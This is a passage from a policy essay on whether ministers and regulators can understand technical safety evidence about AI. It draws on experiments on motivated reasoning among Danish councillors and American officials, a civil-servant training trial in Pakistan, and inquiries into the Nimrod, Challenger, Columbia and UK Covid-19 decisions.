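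The cyber argument about taking a model offline within seven days shows how this could work. The questions below are illustrations and do not come from the paper:

| Ability | Possible question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | What does the developer claim it can do within seven days? | Detect a new type of attack and take the model offline, which is different from preventing the attack |
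| Reason | Why is it not enough for each team to meet its own deadline? | Time lost between the steps could take the total past seven days |
| Predict | What happens if detection takes three days instead of one? | The total rises to nine days and the claim fails |
| Challenge | What might the argument have left out? | Harm done before the shutdown, or harm other than financial loss |
| Revise | In a drill, staff ignored the order to shut the model down. What now? | Stop relying on the shutdown claim until the developer has dealt with the cause |

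None of these questions requires knowledge of machine learning. An executive who answered them correctly would understand what the decision depended on, though they would still be unable to check the monitoring software. Executives would also learn from any wrong answers which points to raise with the technical reviewer before signing anything.

The approach has no results yet, and it would face practical problems in a ministry. Advisers could coach a minister in the expected answers, and the person marking the test might work for the minister. Written answers are also weak evidence because, as Barrett and colleagues warn, AI can now produce documents that look coherent without any human understanding behind them. They argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. Even then, it was not evidence that its readers understood it. A short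 conversation with an independent examiner, with follow-up questions, would be harder to fake.

### Hiring and training

The TAS Hub recommended in 2023 that the British government help regulators recruit technical experts, train existing staff or talk more with academics. It also pointed out that other countries usually rely on national laboratories with strong scientific expertise to help monitor and evaluate AI. In its response to the consultation, the government announced investment to help regulators build "practical, technical expertise". It also launched a pilot service in which four regulators advise innovators on regulation. The funding announcement is evidence of intent, but judging whether the investment worked would require knowing how many specialists the regulators hired, how long they stayed and whether the heads of those regulators took their advice.

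Guha and colleagues suggest ways for governments to manage with fewer specialists. Governments could collect reports of harmful AI behaviour and pass them to the agencies already responsible, as the US does with the side effects of drugs. They could also supervise private auditors instead of examining every system themselves, which would give a small agency access to expertise it could not afford to employ. But Guha and colleagues warn that auditors paid by companies may approve whatever they see. The agency would still need enough staff to recognise a poor audit, and its head would still have to decide how much to rely on an audit that the staff consider sound.

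*Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills, say government leaders* (Horton, 2026) describes a British conference in April 2026 at which Claudia Lundie of the Home Office said that leaders should become "effective owners" of AI systems, not technical experts. She wanted AI training to start with "the questions to ask" instead of which button to press. The Home Office had therefore taught its staff about governance, ethics and safety before teaching them the tools. Gemma Elsworth of the Department for Work and Pensions wanted everyone, including the most senior leader, to understand AI broadly, and specialist teams to know it in more depth.

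This division of labour is sensible and fits what an executive can realistically learn. But it is the opinion of two officials who run such programmes, and neither gave figures for how many senior people had taken part. Lundie added that much commercial training uses examples from sales and marketing, which mean little to officials. An executive who may have to restrict an AI system would need different examples again, such as an evaluation whose main result changes with the scoring rule.

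The Government AI Campus, which includes the AI Readiness Check, is the programme with the largest stated reach. Apolitical says the Campus supports a million public servants, but that number does not show how many have finished a course or how many of them head an agency. Google.org, the philanthropic arm of a company that develops frontier models, also supports the Campus. This does not make its courses biased, but a government that uses them to train regulators should check who wrote the material on risk.

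Officials have to fit even a good course around their other work. In one of the surveys Dunton reported, 57% of respondents spent between five and ten hours a week in meetings, and another 28% spent between ten and 20. Apolitical's report concluded that officials were "just too short on time". A long course in AI evaluation is therefore a lot to ask of a minister. An hour with the technical reviewer on a case the minister is about to decide would be easier to arrange and more obviously useful.

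## Experiments on how politicians and officials read evidence

An hour with the technical reviewer helps only if the minister takes in what the reviewer says. Some ministers may lack the skill to interpret the evidence, while others may have the skill but want a particular answer and read the evidence to fit it. Psychologists call the latter motivated reasoning, and contrast it with reasoning by people who want the right conclusion, whatever it is.

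Clearer explanations should help a minister who lacks the skill to interpret evidence, but may do little for one who wants the evidence to support a particular conclusion. A government that plans to train its executives therefore needs to know which problem it has. Surveys are a poor way to find out, because people seldom notice that they are reading selectively. Researchers have instead given politicians identical figures under different labels and compared their answers.

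### Identical figures, different labels

In November 2014, Danish political scientists invited all 2,445 of the country's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Danish councillors are responsible for services such as schools and care for the elderly, and often have to decide whether to contract them out to private companies, an issue the parties have argued about for decades. The researchers first measured how strongly each councillor preferred public to private provision. Later in the survey, they presented invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and asked which school did better.

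The figures were numbers of parents, so councillors had to work out the satisfaction rates themselves, which were 84% at one school and 75% at the other. Only one answer was right. Some councillors, chosen at random, saw the schools labelled A and B, while the rest saw one labelled public and the other private. A second version was about road maintenance.

With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference. With the political labels, an estimated 84% to 98% answered correctly when the figures fully supported their views, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures fully contradicted them. Attitudes had a statistically significant effect in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern.

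The neutral labels help separate mistakes in arithmetic from the effect of attitudes. About a quarter of councillors got the answer wrong when nothing political was at stake, presumably because they miscalculated or didn't try hard enough. Guessing would produce 50% correct answers, so the group that scored 38% did worse than chance, although councillors with the same opinions had done well enough when the schools were labelled A and B.

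The very high scores also probably overstate how well councillors read the evidence. Only about three-quarters of councillors could solve the neutral problem, so some who answered correctly with the political labels probably chose the right school because they expected it to do better. Similarly, an executive who correctly repeats the conclusion of a safety report may have understood the report or may already have agreed with it.

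The researchers also tested whether more evidence would help. They gave all the councillors figures comparing a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injury. Some saw results for one type of injury, others for three or five, and the same provider did better on every type, by about 83% to 75%. The researchers expected councillors to find it harder to hold on to a wrong answer as the evidence grew.

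When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most and least inclined to believe it grew from 28 percentage points with data on one type of injury to 50 with data on five. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the result and became better at spotting it, while those who disliked it hardly changed. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but not by a statistically significant amount. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that more information makes politicians more biased, and better evidence that it did not help the councillors who most needed it. If executives react the same way, a longer annex of test results would mostly reassure those who already accept a safety case's conclusion.

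### Having to justify an answer

Studies of the public had found that people think harder and often show less bias when they must give reasons. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested whether the same holds for politicians, who have to explain their decisions to voters, journalists and opponents. They gave 889 Danish councillors a table showing satisfaction rates of 83.0% and 74.7% for two suppliers of care for the elderly. They warned some councillors that they would have to write an argument for their answer, aimed at someone who thought the other supplier was better.

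The councillors seem to have come from the same survey as those in the school experiment, because both teams invited every Danish councillor in the same month and had members in common. The new experiment therefore extends the earlier one but doesn't independently confirm it. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people whose views the figures most contradicted and among those whose views they most supported.

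| Participants | Figures contradict their views | Figures support their views | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer made councillors rely more on their attitudes and less on the figures. It seemed to have the opposite effect on the public, but the evidence for that is weaker. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.09), and it weakened further when the researchers included respondents who had failed an attention check. The difference between the effects on councillors and on the public was statistically significant.

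Laziness does not explain the councillors' result very well. In a separate experiment in 2016, Christensen and Moynihan had 718 councillors click on boxes to reveal information about two schools. Those who had to justify their answer kept the boxes open for 29.3 seconds on average, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. They worked harder, but the researchers did not measure bias in that experiment, so they could not show how the councillors used the extra effort.

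Christensen and Moynihan suspect that politicians learn to treat a request for reasons as a request to defend a position, because voters punish inconsistency. They found that the justification requirement significantly increased bias among experienced councillors but not among those first elected the year before. This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect was 2.04 for experienced councillors and 0.68 for new ones, with standard errors of 0.95 and 1.08. The difference between them is 1.36, and its standard error is

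√(0.95² + 1.08²) ≈ 1.44

so it could easily be due to chance.

The councillors' written arguments are more suggestive. Experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often turned to local conditions, such as fairness or staff education, when they didn't. These can be good reasons for choosing a supplier, but they do not show which supplier's users were more satisfied.

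This is a reason for caution about asking executives to explain in writing why they accept a safety case. The Personal Understanding Statement proposed by Barrett and colleagues might prompt the same kind of advocacy from a minister who has already announced a decision. Unlike the Danish task, though, it also asks the decision-maker to predict, challenge and revise. Asking for the statement before the minister takes a public position would probably reduce the risk, but these experiments did not test the timing.

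### Does numeracy help?

The Danish researchers adapted their task from an American experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. The participants were members of the public, and some of them saw these invented results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

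On these figures, people who used the cream were less likely to get better. The rash got better for 223 of the 298 people who used it (74.8%) and for 107 of the 128 who did not (83.6%). The cream appears to work at first glance because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also switched the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer only sometimes favoured the ban.

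More numerate participants did much better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, liberals and conservatives tended to find the answer that suited their politics, and the gap between them was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting a first impression they like but calculating further to find a better answer when they dislike it. If so, a statistics course might make ministers more divided over risk.

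Later studies have produced conflicting results on whether this happens. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) counts four successful replications, one by two members of the original team and one in Australia on climate change. It also reports a new study of 746 people, mostly British, using invented data on immigration and radicalisation. People again read the figures to suit their politics, but the more numerate were not more polarised. The sample was less than half the planned 1,600, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

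Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted the replications differently, listing one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. They did not mention two of the American replications that Connor and colleagues had counted as successes. The original researchers had suggested that some failures were due to small or unrepresentative samples, so the team recruited 2,355 people, twice the original sample, from a panel designed to represent the American population. One of the original researchers had first confirmed that the panel was suitable. The team also published its analysis plan in advance.

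Each participant answered a question about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. More numerate people were also more accurate, and by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they would have liked the answer. On gun control, the issue in the original experiment, the pattern even ran the other way. Identity made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy, and only two points, which was not statistically significant, among the rest. ("Below-average" here means below the median.)

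This is the strongest of the replications described here, because it is large and answered the original team's objection. It suggests that numeracy helps people read politically charged data, but that they still read it more accurately when they like the answer. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* similarly reports that more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but that their errors were just as biased towards their existing attitudes.

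Numerate people may also need a prompt to use their skill. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, failed to replicate the original effect too. But when they asked participants to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose the correct one, even if it contradicted their beliefs. A technical reviewer could do the same in a briefing by setting out two readings of a test result and asking the executive which one the data support.

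### Officials who accept expert findings

Despite the Danish results, it may be worth presenting politicians with unwelcome evidence. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) used a national survey of local and state policymakers in the US to present established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that Republicans would welcome some of the findings and Democrats others. He compared officials who saw the findings with those who did not, and also compared the same officials' answers before and after. Officials who saw the findings moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side.

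According to Lee's online appendix, the survey went to a random sample from a list that covered elected and appointed officials in nearly all American states, counties and towns with at least 1,000 people. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran the published analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and reproduced it almost perfectly. Their check makes a calculation error unlikely, but they used the same data, so it does not show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

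Lee's results can be reconciled with the Danish ones because the studies presented evidence differently. The Danish councillors received raw numbers and had to draw their own conclusions, which left room for error, while Lee's officials received a conclusion that experts had already drawn. A person can misread a table and still accept a clear statement of what it means. This is encouraging for technical reviewers who state their findings plainly, but it also makes the executive more dependent on having chosen the right reviewers.

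Officials can also update on evidence without coming to agree with one another. If members of both parties shift their beliefs equally towards an expert finding, the gap between them stays the same. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared American officials with the public and found that officials were consistently better informed about the facts but no less divided over them by party.

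In Grossmann's *When policymakers follow informed expertise*, a podcast for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described an experiment in which he briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills. Cosponsoring a bill has political consequences, unlike answering a survey, so this is a useful check on Lee's result. But the legislators who cosponsored bills after a briefing may have been undecided, so the experiment may not tell us whether a briefing can change the mind of someone already committed to the other side.

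### Training that changed a decision

The most ambitious experiment tried to change how officials judge evidence in general. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with an academy in Pakistan that trains government officials. The paper calls these officials "deputy ministers", which is misleading because they win their posts in a competitive exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as civil servants. The researchers had access to nearly all the officials who entered service in one year.

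Each official was randomly assigned one of two books by lottery. One was *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to methods for telling whether a policy caused an outcome or merely coincided with it. The other was a self-help book, which served as a placebo. Officials in both groups then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and discussed the book in a workshop. The training counted towards their graduation from the academy, so they had reason to take it seriously.

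Later, the officials had to choose between two real policy options, treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms or building school computer labs. They then read a summary of a randomised trial that had found long-term benefits from deworming, and chose again. Among officials who had studied causal inference, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The placebo group did not respond this way, and some of its members moved their beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence.

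Mehmood and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that trained officials just wanted to please their teachers. They suggested that participants choose the computer labs, so officials who switched to deworming were going against the hint. Only those who had expected deworming to have a smaller effect than the trial found made the switch, as one would expect if they were responding to the trial's result.

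The training also raised the amount of public money officials would spend on a randomised trial by 300% and halved the amount they would spend on correlational data. Four to six months after the workshop, they scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group on exams in research methods and public policy. These are very large effects for a book and a workshop, which is a reason to want a replication before relying on them.

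Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered the trial together with a second experiment in December 2022, more than a year after the first paper appeared. Their registry entry, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2022), therefore cannot show that they chose their outcomes before they saw the results.

A similar course for AI regulators would have to teach different material. Nobody can run a randomised trial of whether an advanced model causes a catastrophe, and safety cases rely mostly on tests, monitoring records and argument. Officials who had learned to prefer randomised trials might dismiss this evidence too readily or, worse, wait for a trial that will never happen. Officials made better use of a study after they had learned why that kind of study was credible, and this more general lesson carries over to AI.

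### Skill or motive

The Pakistani trial does not cleanly test whether the problem is skill or motive. The course had similar effects on officials with high and low maths scores on entry, so it did not simply make up for weak arithmetic. It changed which evidence officials valued as well as what they understood. The officials were also new and had no public record on deworming to defend, so motive had little chance to affect how they read the evidence.

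The Danish experiments are better at detecting motive because they changed only the labels. If councillors had merely lacked skill, they would have made as many mistakes about schools A and B as about public and private schools, and their opinions would not have predicted which mistakes they made. A lack of skill also cannot easily explain why they relied more on their attitudes when they had to justify their answers.

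Prior beliefs could also explain the bias, without poor arithmetic or wishful thinking. A councillor with good reason to believe that private schools are worse may rationally doubt a single table that favours one, even though the question was only about the figures shown. Stagnaro and colleagues could test this explanation because they had asked people beforehand what they believed about each issue. Accounting for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 percentage points, while prior beliefs had a separate effect of about six points. Prior beliefs therefore explain part of the bias but not most of it, at least among the American public.

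Skill still matters a great deal. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 American adults the skin cream or handgun problem. Accuracy was 75% higher when they saw the data on number lines instead of in a table, and the benefit did not depend on whether the data suited their politics. Many of the errors with tables must therefore have come from the difficulty of the format. The most numerate people were more biased when the researchers measured political views by prior attitudes to gun control, but not when they used political identity. This may partly explain why the replications disagree.

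Both explanations are probably right, and they call for different remedies. Simpler figures, training and plainly stated findings can reduce mistakes that executives make because the evidence is hard to understand. These measures do not change executives' preferences, so governments also need procedures that make selective reading harder, such as asking executives to interpret the evidence before they know which policy it favours.

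### From councillors to ministers

None of these experiments tested a cabinet minister or the head of a regulator. Most participants who held public office were councillors or other local and state officials, and few of the Danish councillors were full-time politicians. An agency head may behave differently, because politicians are supposed to take sides and regulators are not. Christensen and Moynihan cite research in which judges and lawyers were less biased than the public when assessing legal information, and a study in which discussion with colleagues reduced bias among policy professionals at international organisations. The head of a technical regulator may be more like these professionals than like a councillor, while a minister is probably more like a councillor.

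The tasks were also short and usually had no consequences. In 2016, the Danish councillors spent less than half a minute on average reading about the schools. They knew the figures in their surveys were invented, and they could not consult an adviser or answer "don't know". A minister deciding whether to restrict an AI system would have more time, more help and much more to lose. Higher stakes might make the minister more careful, but they could equally strengthen the wish for a convenient answer.

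None of the experiments concerned AI or the risk of a catastrophe. Private provision of public services had divided Danish parties for more than 20 years, so most councillors came to the task with an opinion. A minister may have no party line to follow on whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but can have other motives. For example, a minister who has promised to attract AI companies has a reason to find the evidence reassuring.

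Selective reading would be harder to detect with a safety case, because reasonable reviewers can disagree about how much it proves. The researchers could count mistakes because every table had one correct answer. A regulator's staff could still use the Danish method by removing the developer's name from a test result and asking the head of the agency what it shows, then restoring the name and asking again. A different answer would suggest that the name affected the reading, rather than trouble with the arithmetic.

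## Inquiries into decisions taken on misunderstood technical advice

Public inquiries examine real decisions that ended badly, whereas the Danish councillors read invented figures. Inquiries can also question witnesses and read the documents that reached the people in charge. Four such inquiries looked into a British military aircraft, two American space shuttles and the UK's response to Covid-19. Readers can follow technical advice through their reports, from the specialists who produced it to the people who acted on it.

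### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, because leaking fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) was the report of the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he called the accident a "pure tech failure".

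The Nimrod case is the closest of the four to frontier AI because the document that failed was a safety case. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's project team wrote the third and accepted the whole, while QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review*.

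The specialists had the information they needed. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and BAE had listed the danger of a fire around the hot pipe as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. According to the review's summary, which Parallel Project Training republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE still gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work.

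The project team and QinetiQ both missed this. The review found that the project team had not read BAE's reports carefully, and that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading them at all. The project team then classed the risk from hazard H73 as tolerable.

The people who accepted the safety case therefore did not understand the hazard, but this had little to do with technical literacy. Looking after the aircraft was the project team's job, and asking how many hazards are still open does not require an engineering degree. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, attributed the failure to officials' assumptions that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, that the safety system worked because it was complex, and that they could relax once they had hired the manufacturer to write the case.

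A lack of technical knowledge may have mattered more at the top. Haddon-Cave complained of a "triumph of generalists over specialists", in which power over decisions and budgets moved away from the people who knew the aircraft. A former senior officer told him that an ambitious officer had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of the budget. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that organisational causes had damaged both the project team's ability to do its job and the oversight of its work. A generalist in charge of cuts might not realise that the cuts have left nobody with time to read a safety case. The literacy gap could plausibly do harm this way, but indirectly, through its effect on the reviewers.

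The Nimrod case was mostly a failure of scrutiny, caused by financial pressure and complacency. The review recommended shorter, plainer safety cases, but these would help only people who read them.

It also shows a minister relying on others. When the review came out, the defence secretary said in a statement carried by WiredGov that he was certain the Nimrod remained safe to fly. He cited the steps the ministry had taken and the personal assurances of the Chief of the Air Staff. The steps included ending air-to-air refuelling and tightening inspections, both of which an outsider could check. The assurances, however sincere, were weaker evidence by Goldman's tests, because they came from the head of the air force, which flew the aircraft, had an interest in the answer and had a poor record on the Nimrod.

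### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its two booster rockets, and one joint had failed in unusually cold weather.

In a teleconference the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was for a night below freezing. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then gave NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

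The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against launching, or that its engineers still opposed the launch. The commission thought the officials would very probably have postponed if they had known. Because the warning never reached them, nobody can say whether they would have understood it.

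The managers on the call did hear the warning, and they were technical people. But the engineers had made their case badly. The discussion concentrated on the earlier launches that had damaged O-rings, and these showed no clear link with temperature, because damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F. The commission later added the launches without damage. The O-rings had suffered on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was

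7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results. Still, a manager with no engineering training could have followed the comparison, and nobody on the call presented it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, looked at a wider difference between engineers and managers. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would make a mission fail:

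| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts the managers' confidence. It fits the manufacturer's engineers less well, since they knew the engines best and were still far more optimistic than the engineers at Marshall. Working for the company that sold the engines may partly explain their optimism.

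Managers could point to a run of successes, but it was too short to settle the matter. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. With a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. With a chance of 1 in 100,000 it is almost 100%. Both estimates therefore predicted the record that NASA had. (By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.)

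In one of Feynman's examples, officials really did misunderstand the technical evidence. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Engineers use that term for a structure that can bear three times its expected load without damage. Feynman compared the O-ring to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. That bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not expect any crack. The O-ring erosion was likewise a sign that the design was failing.

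Feynman did not blame ignorance alone. He accused managers of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability, "for internal or external consumption", and left open whether they believed their own figure. He also held a minority view. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, he threatened to resign unless the commission published it, and it appeared as an appendix.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on years of archival research and many interviews. She argued that the managers had followed the rules, contrary to the popular story that they broke them and gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. After each flight, engineers and managers had together examined the O-ring damage, explained it and recorded it as an acceptable risk, so each new case looked normal by the standard of the last. Vaughan called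 this the "normalization of deviance". Thiokol's engineers had taken part, and had themselves certified the joint as safe to fly.

On this view, the managers at the teleconference who treated the engineers' argument as weak were applying the same standard they applied to every other argument. NASA's rules required engineers to support a recommendation with data, and the managers asked for data. The engineers had a well-founded worry about the cold but could not yet quantify it, and their proposed limit contradicted their own earlier judgements. Vaughan does not deny that NASA was under pressure to launch. She thinks the pressure had become so much a part of ordinary work that nobody had to consciously choose to put the schedule before safety.

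Feynman and Vaughan agree on more than it seems, since both describe standards that slipped a little with each successful flight, and Feynman noted that officials behaved "as if they understood it". They differ over how much blame managers deserve, which affects the remedy. Lessons in engineering and probability would help if managers were merely ignorant, but if Vaughan is right, they would have changed little, because people with excellent training had reached the same conclusion. Her account better explains the teleconference, particularly why the engineers found it so hard to win the argument, though it does not excuse a figure of 1 in 100,000.

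### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam insulation had come off its fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the hole and the wing failed, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that NASA had known about the foam impact for most of the flight.

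Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. They wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them. Spaceflight Now reproduces the board's day-by-day account of these exchanges. Without pictures, the engineers had to rely on Crater, a computer model of debris damage. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston. This was the first mission on which its new analysts ran the model without supervision from experienced colleagues, and nobody asked the California team for help.

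The engineers presented their results on slides that Boeing had prepared. The board reprinted one of them with criticisms by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on the presentation of information. The slide's title began "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". This referred to the choice of test models, but a busy reader would take it to mean that the real damage was probably smaller than predicted. Below the title were 11 short sentences at six levels of indentation. The important fact was at the bottom: the tests behind the model had used debris of about three cubic inches, while the foam that hit Columbia might have measured 1,920 cubic inches.

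That is a 640-fold difference, though the board later put it at 400-fold. NASA could learn very little from the model about an object so far outside its range, and Tufte suggested that the slide's title should have called the models irrelevant. He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board. The board could easily see how a senior manager could read the slide and not realise that it dealt with a threat to life.

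A reader without aerospace training could have understood a plainer version of the slide, such as "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested, so we do not know whether the wing is safe." The slide went first to an engineering support group, whose manager then summarised the findings aloud for the more senior team in charge of the mission. That team therefore heard a shorter version of a slide that was already misleading. The board saw this as a general pattern, in which information gets "rolled-up" and simplified at each level until weak signals disappear.

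There is good evidence that the chair of the senior team could recognise poor analysis. Foam had also struck a shuttle on a flight three months earlier, and NASA had found reasons to keep flying. During Columbia's mission the chair asked to see those reasons and admitted in an email that they were "lousy". The board found other reasons why managers did not act on such doubts. NASA was under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time, its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and managers told the board that "we couldn't have done anything about it anyway". But the board thought a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

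The refusal to request pictures came before the final briefing, so it is hard to blame on the slide. The board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. In theory, a safety case puts the burden back on the people who want to proceed, but the Nimrod's did not, because everyone assumed the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave counted 12 parallels between the Nimrod and Columbia accidents, including spending cuts, outsourcing and "PowerPoint engineering".

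A more clearly worded slide would have given the managers a fair chance to understand the danger, but it might not have changed their minds. By 2003, foam had hit so many shuttles without disaster that people saw it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two shuttle accidents, adopted Vaughan's idea of normalised deviance, and blamed NASA's whole organisation for both.

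### Covid-19 in the UK

The managers involved in the accidents mostly had technical backgrounds. In the pandemic, elected ministers received the technical advice, so it offers the best evidence of the four cases on the literacy gap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, studied how the country's four governments made decisions. *Volume II* (Hallett, 2025) includes a section on how well ministers understood scientific advice.

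Most of that advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Its minutes gave the government a consensus view. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, also briefed Prime Minister Boris Johnson in person.

Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Vallance said he often had to explain the same concept many times, and that it was "hard work sometimes" to make sure Johnson had understood a graph. In private notes from May 2020 he described the prime minister as "clearly bamboozled". Vallance wrote these notes at the end of long days and never meant to publish them, so they are candid but not necessarily fair. He did not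 think Johnson was unusual. In his evidence he recalled that science advisers from other European countries had laughed in recognition when one of them described a leader's trouble with exponential growth.

The Inquiry's clearest example is the difference between a forecast and a scenario. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the number of cases in a week's time. A scenario explores what would happen under a given condition, such as the government taking no further action. Suppose a scenario without restrictions has 1,000 people a day entering hospital, but the government brings in restrictions and the number peaks at 300. The model may still have been good, because it described what would happen without restrictions.

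Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp this distinction. In the autumn of 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown to the public. When the worst did not happen, politicians and newspapers attacked the modellers for bad predictions. Ministers may have misunderstood the scenarios, or they may have understood them and found the frightening numbers useful. Whitty's evidence suggests misunderstanding. He said the scientists had not presented scenarios as predictions, but people had often read them that way.

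Johnson had difficulty with the scientific advice throughout the pandemic, and poor explanation is not a convincing excuse. The modellers wrote guides to the main concepts, two of them joined the government's Covid taskforce part-time, and a senior scientist often attended its meetings to answer questions. Johnson himself thought that Vallance and Whitty had done an "excellent job" of presenting the science. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the person in charge still had trouble with the advice after capable specialists had explained it repeatedly.

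SAGE's minutes only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were, and Whitty told the Inquiry they should have done so from the start. The minutes also left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, feared that a single view would steer ministers towards a narrow range of policies. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice, arguing that a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view instead of one that many experts had tested.

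Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam. She kept the consensus, but wanted future minutes to give the level of confidence, point out uncertainties and explain where they come from. This seems right for readers who cannot judge between experts, and the scientists would only have to write a few more sentences.

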